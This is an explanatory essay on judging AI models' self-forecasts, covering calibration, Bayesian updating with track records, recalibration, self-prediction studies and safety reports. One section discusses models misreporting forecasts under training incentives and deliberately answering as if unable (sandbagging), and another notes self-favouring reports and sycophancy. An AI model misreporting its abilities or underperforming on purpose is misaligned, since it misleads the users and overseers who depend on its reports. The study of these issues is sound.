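Training cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but this improvement is less impressive than it looks. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents had mostly learned to expect failure. Forecasting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054 (lower is better).

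These results could come from the agent remembering its track record or getting better at judging how hard a task is. The chores come in a few recurring types, such as heating or cleaning an object, and the agent may have learned which types it fails at. Without another model's results on the same tasks, the experiment can't show whether the agent learned anything specific to itself.

The adventure games gave some evidence that the agent could foresee how a single attempt would go. For attempts at the same game, AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, with no gain over the whole game. All attempts at a game start from the same text, so at the first step they can differ only in the agent's opening move. The agent had apparently learned to recognise a promising move, but another model that read the same move might have recognised it too.

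## When should a model's forecast about itself be trusted?

A model's forecast about itself is worth acting on if it changes the user's estimate enough to change her decision. Whether it does depends as much on her record of the model's past performance as on the model itself, and she can work it out from past cases.

### Combining a forecast with the record

Suppose the record gives a task a 30% chance of success, and the user asks the model whether it will succeed. On similar tasks in the past, the model said yes before 60% of its successes and 40% of its failures, so a yes is 1.5 times as common before a success as before a failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of success by this ratio:

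odds after the answer = odds before × (share of successes with that answer ÷ share of failures with that answer).

The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. A yes multiplies them by 60 ÷ 40, which raises them to 0.64, a 39% chance. A no multiplies them by 40 ÷ 60, which lowers the chance to 22%.

If a success gains as much as a failure loses, the user should hand over any task with a better than even chance:

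| Chance from the record | After a yes | After a no | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 22% | Decline either way |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | Follow the answer |
| 70% | 78% | 61% | Hand over either way |

This model's answer matters only when its track record gives it a 40% to 60% chance of success. The login bug has a 70% chance, so the user doesn't need to ask. A model that always says yes has a ratio of 1, so its answer never changes anything.

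The range of track records for which a forecast can change the user's decision depends on the stakes. If a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*, the user should hand over a task when its chance of success exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). For a repair that could do ten times as much damage as good, this threshold is 91%. A forecast of success then changes the decision for a task with a 90% record, because it raises the chance to 93%, but not for a task with a 50% record, whose chance stays below the threshold.

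The ratio of 1.5 is realistic. A yes-or-no forecast with these rates has an AUROC of 0.60, slightly below what Kaddour and colleagues measured for the forecasts their two best coding agents made before starting work.

The ratio has to come from past tasks that the record treats as alike, or the user will count the same information twice. Model A from the earlier worked example solved 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and said yes to exactly the easy ones. Its ratio over all tasks is 4. A user who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones starts at 50%, and a yes correctly raises her estimate to 80%. A user whose record already puts easy tasks at 80% would reach 94% if she multiplied the odds by 4, but the model still solves only 80% of them. The ratio among easy tasks alone is 1, because the model says yes to all of them whether or not it goes on to solve them.

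Estimating the ratio also takes more cases than many users have. Suppose the agent said yes before 21 of the 35 bugs it fixed and 26 of the 65 it didn't. The ratio is 1.5, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.0, which would make the answer uninformative, to 2.2. The agent failed on only six of the log's 20 single-file bugs, far too few to estimate a separate ratio for that group.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

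When a model states percentages, the user also has to correct for its overconfidence. Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the success rate of similar past forecasts. If an agent completed 35% of the tasks for which it forecast about 75%, the user should read its next 75% as 35%. She can group forecasts into bins, fit an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling), or fit a curve of any shape that never falls (isotonic regression). *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, points out that the order of overconfident probabilities may still be informative.

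Recalibrating a model's forecasts with a curve that always rises can't improve their order. The higher of two forecasts stays higher, so the AUROC stays the same. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that recalibration can reduce only the error that comes from poor calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) therefore calls calibration the fixable part of forecasting and discrimination the hard part.

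*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1. The model's output probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of the decisions were correct. Recalibration lowered the average confidence to 53%, while the AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. The Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.27, which is still worse than the 0.25 that stating 53% every time would have scored. Recalibration removed the average overconfidence but left many individual probabilities wrong.

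A model's forecasts may add nothing to its track record even when they are very well calibrated. Platt scaling made GPT-5.2-Codex's judgements of its own patches almost perfectly calibrated, but they still ranked the patches little better than chance. Most of the corrected probabilities must therefore be fairly close to the base rate of 35%, which the user already knew. Asking the model to look for bugs worked less well than Platt scaling. Kaddour and colleagues report that it raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52 and left the calibration error at 0.30.

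Forecasts can also have a good overall AUROC but be useless on one kind of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) estimated GPT-5-mini's confidence from 20 answers to each question. After recalibration, the share of answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.81 on the whole benchmark. On the safety questions, every method the paper tested had an AUROC of about 0.50, with or without recalibration.

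Recalibrating each kind of task separately can raise the overall AUROC because it adds information from the track record. In the same worked example, Model C judged easy and hard tasks equally well, and separate recalibration turns its yes-or-no answers into four probabilities (90%, 63%, 37% and 10%). Combining its answers with the outsider's forecast therefore raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.86, although the model is no better at ranking tasks within either group.

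The same effect can reverse a comparison between forecasters. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found 66 cases in which one set of scores had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC when the tasks were pooled. Aligning the scores task by task removed all 66 reversals without changing the AUROC on any task.

### Predicting failure is easier than choosing a remedy

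A low forecast leaves the user to decide what to do instead. In August 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, tested whether a model's confidence helps with that choice. They ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways. These are the results on the 423 problems they kept for testing:

| Method | Average tokens per problem | Problems solved |
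|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Repeated self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Deliberation among several agents | 622,100 | 88.9% |

Before any attempt, the model estimated its chance of solving each problem directly. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 and were far better calibrated than those of the coding agents. The model solved 97% of the 74 problems with forecasts of at least 80%, and 22% of the 104 with forecasts between 20% and 40%.

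Low forecasts were much less useful for choosing a method. Among those 104 problems, self-correction was the least resource-intensive method that worked for 40%, the three-role team for 13% and deliberation for 12%. No method worked for 14%. The researchers also tried to use the confidence the model stated after its direct attempt to find the problems that only deliberation could solve, which made up 4% of the total. When they picked the problems with the lowest confidence, about 10% of their picks were right, averaged over different cutoffs.

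Yang, Jiang and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose a method for each problem, trying it directly if the forecast was at least 70% and using self-correction otherwise. This solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens per problem. When gpt-oss chose among the methods itself, it solved 73.8% with 71,300. But using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600, so using the forecasts saved only about 5% of the tokens and solved two fewer problems. The model was confident about fewer than a third of the problems, and self-correction presumably uses few extra tokens on easy ones.

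The researchers also asked other models to predict gpt-oss's success. Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.74 and Gemma 3 27B had 0.77, about the same as the 0.76 from the benchmark's own difficulty ratings. The gap between these scores and the 0.86 for gpt-oss's own forecasts is much larger than the advantage of about 0.01 in earlier cross-prediction tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of model-specific self-assessment.

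That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure for gpt-oss covers only 329 of the 423 problems, while the other models gave estimates for all of them. In most of the missing cases, gpt-oss ran out of tokens before giving a number, often because it had started solving the problem. The missing problems aren't a random sample, since gpt-oss's direct attempts succeeded on 70% of them and 52% of the rest. It may also have based some of its estimates on trial attempts. And without a test of how well gpt-oss predicts Llama and Gemma, we can't rule out that it is simply the best forecaster of the three.

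Accurate self-assessment in one subject didn't carry over to another, either. When gpt-oss judged its answers after giving them, its AUROC was 0.88 in mathematics but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two sets of biology questions. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.86 and 0.73 on the same two sets. Users have to test a model's self-assessments separately for each kind of work.

### When the record is thin or out of date

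A model's forecast about itself should carry the most weight when the user has little other evidence. Model A's answer was worth a factor of 4 to a user who couldn't sort her tasks and nothing to a user who could. The first user should therefore expect the same forecasts to become less useful as her log grows and she learns to sort the tasks in it.

A new version of a model makes only part of the log out of date. Most of what makes a task difficult is common to many models, so the log's ranking of tasks should largely still hold, but the new version's overall success rate may be quite different. Models judge their general ability badly, so the new version's forecasts are a poor way to estimate that rate. A sample of new attempts is better, though 30 attempts still leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

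A model's forecast most deserves extra weight when it concerns facts the model has stored, because on such questions a model's own activations showed a small advantage over another model's. The user with the login bug might learn more by asking whether the agent knows an obscure library than whether the repair will succeed. She can check the answer by asking the agent to describe one of the library's functions and comparing the description with the manual.

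### Blind spots that self-reports can't reveal

An outside record can show differences that a model fails to perceive, and no improvement in the model's honesty or calibration would remove that advantage. Mahran (2026) argues formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a system can't discover from its own perceptions which differences it fails to perceive.

The argument assumes that a system's output depends on an input only through what the system perceives, and that the system keeps no memory between questions. If *P*(*s*) is what the system perceives when shown input *s*, then a self-report, which is also an output, equals *g*(*P*(*s*)) for some function *g*. When the system perceives two inputs as the same, *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂), so its reports about them must also be the same.

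One of Mahran's examples is a system that misreads an 8 as a 3. If it has to copy the final digit of each calculation, and half end in 3 and half in 8, it will get every 3 right and every 8 wrong. A forecast of a 50% chance of being right each time would be perfectly calibrated, but no forecast the system could make would separate its successes from its failures. A marker who can read both digits would find the problem at once.

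The argument doesn't rule out learning about a blind spot from someone else, and it doesn't cover cases where the system sees both inputs side by side. It also applies only to failures to tell inputs apart. Mahran notes that a system able to copy its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt, so its wrong answers are failures of competence. Most language models can copy their prompts this way. For example, an agent may read a bug report correctly and still not know how to fix the bug. The theorem therefore has little bearing on most of the failures a user cares about.

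The same reasoning is more relevant to the internal signals that Yax and colleagues studied, because a forecast that depends only on such a signal is the same for a true belief and a false one that produce the same signal.

### Answers that favour the model

Models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, which makes their favourable forecasts less informative and their unfavourable ones more so. Suppose a model succeeds at half of its tasks, and predicts success before 95% of its successes and 80% of its failures. A prediction of success then raises the chance of success only to 54%, while a prediction of failure lowers it to 20%. A user with a log of past forecasts doesn't need to estimate this bias separately, because the two ratios calculated from the log already include it.

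The log is less useful if the model has a reason to misreport. Training that rewards a model for winning work encourages high forecasts, and training that punishes failed attempts but not refusals encourages low ones. Ratios recorded when nothing depended on the model's answers may not hold once something does. A reward for accurate forecasts, such as the squared-error rule that Hathidara used, removes the incentive only if someone observes the outcome. If the user withholds a task after the model says it would fail, there is no outcome to observe. The user can partly fix this by giving the model a random tenth of those tasks anyway.

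Such trials will reveal honest underestimates but not deliberate ones. Mahran shows that testing can refute a system's false claim to distinguish two inputs, because a system that can't distinguish them must give both the same answer. No test of behaviour can refute a system's claim that it can't distinguish them, since a system that can is always able to answer as if it couldn't. A user can therefore check a model's forecast of success by letting it try the job. If the model forecasts failure, a failed attempt proves little, and a past success should outweigh the forecast.

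### The conversation in which the user asks

A self-report may match later behaviour only because the model can still see what it said. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, tested this with 11 models. Each model answered questions about how it intended to behave in a specific task and then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. The researchers repeated this under about 54 settings per model, varying things such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature, and correlated the stated intentions or attitudes with the behaviour:

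| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.40 in a shared conversation, within the range found in studies of people. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a reliably positive correlation overall.

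The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour wasn't (−0.02). Having the questions in view seems to have changed what the models did. Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, and models with stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes made more stereotyped choices. A user who had measured that pattern could treat a stronger stated intention as a sign of more stereotyped choices.

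Specific questions worked much better than general ones. Answers to a standard personality questionnaire had almost no relation to behaviour, even in the same conversation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduced 300 new items about the habits of language models, and the answers still didn't track behaviour, except for how wordy the models were, so the human vocabulary of standard questionnaires isn't the only problem. Giving models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that it didn't make the models' behaviour match those reports.

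These correlations compare one model under different settings, so they don't measure how well it can predict which tasks it will fail. They do show that a forecast can affect the work that follows. If an agent states its forecast and then starts the job in the same conversation, the user should build her log from jobs done the same way.

A statement of confidence can strongly affect an agent's decisions even when the statement is arbitrary. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let nine open-weight models reason about a question, then inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the model did or did not feel confident in its answer. The model then either answered or called a tool for help. Inserting doubt instead of confidence raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions were right given what the model could do unaided,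 2 points better than changing decisions at random. An agent may therefore act on a bad forecast of its own performance as readily as on a good one.

### Estimates in safety reports

Developers face the user's problem on a larger scale when a model becomes too capable for their tests. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of Anthropic's junior researchers, but most of its autonomy tests were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

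The survey collected people's estimates of a model, but METR's (2026) objections to it also apply to a model's estimate of itself. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier difficulties in getting calibrated answers to similar surveys. A model's forecast would likewise need support from past forecasts and outcomes on comparable work.

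Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the model's statements about itself as part of the welfare assessment. For capabilities, the card's summary cites a wide range of tests. The concern Opus 5 raised most often in the welfare interviews was the integrity of its own self-reports, and it often noted that it can't introspect reliably.
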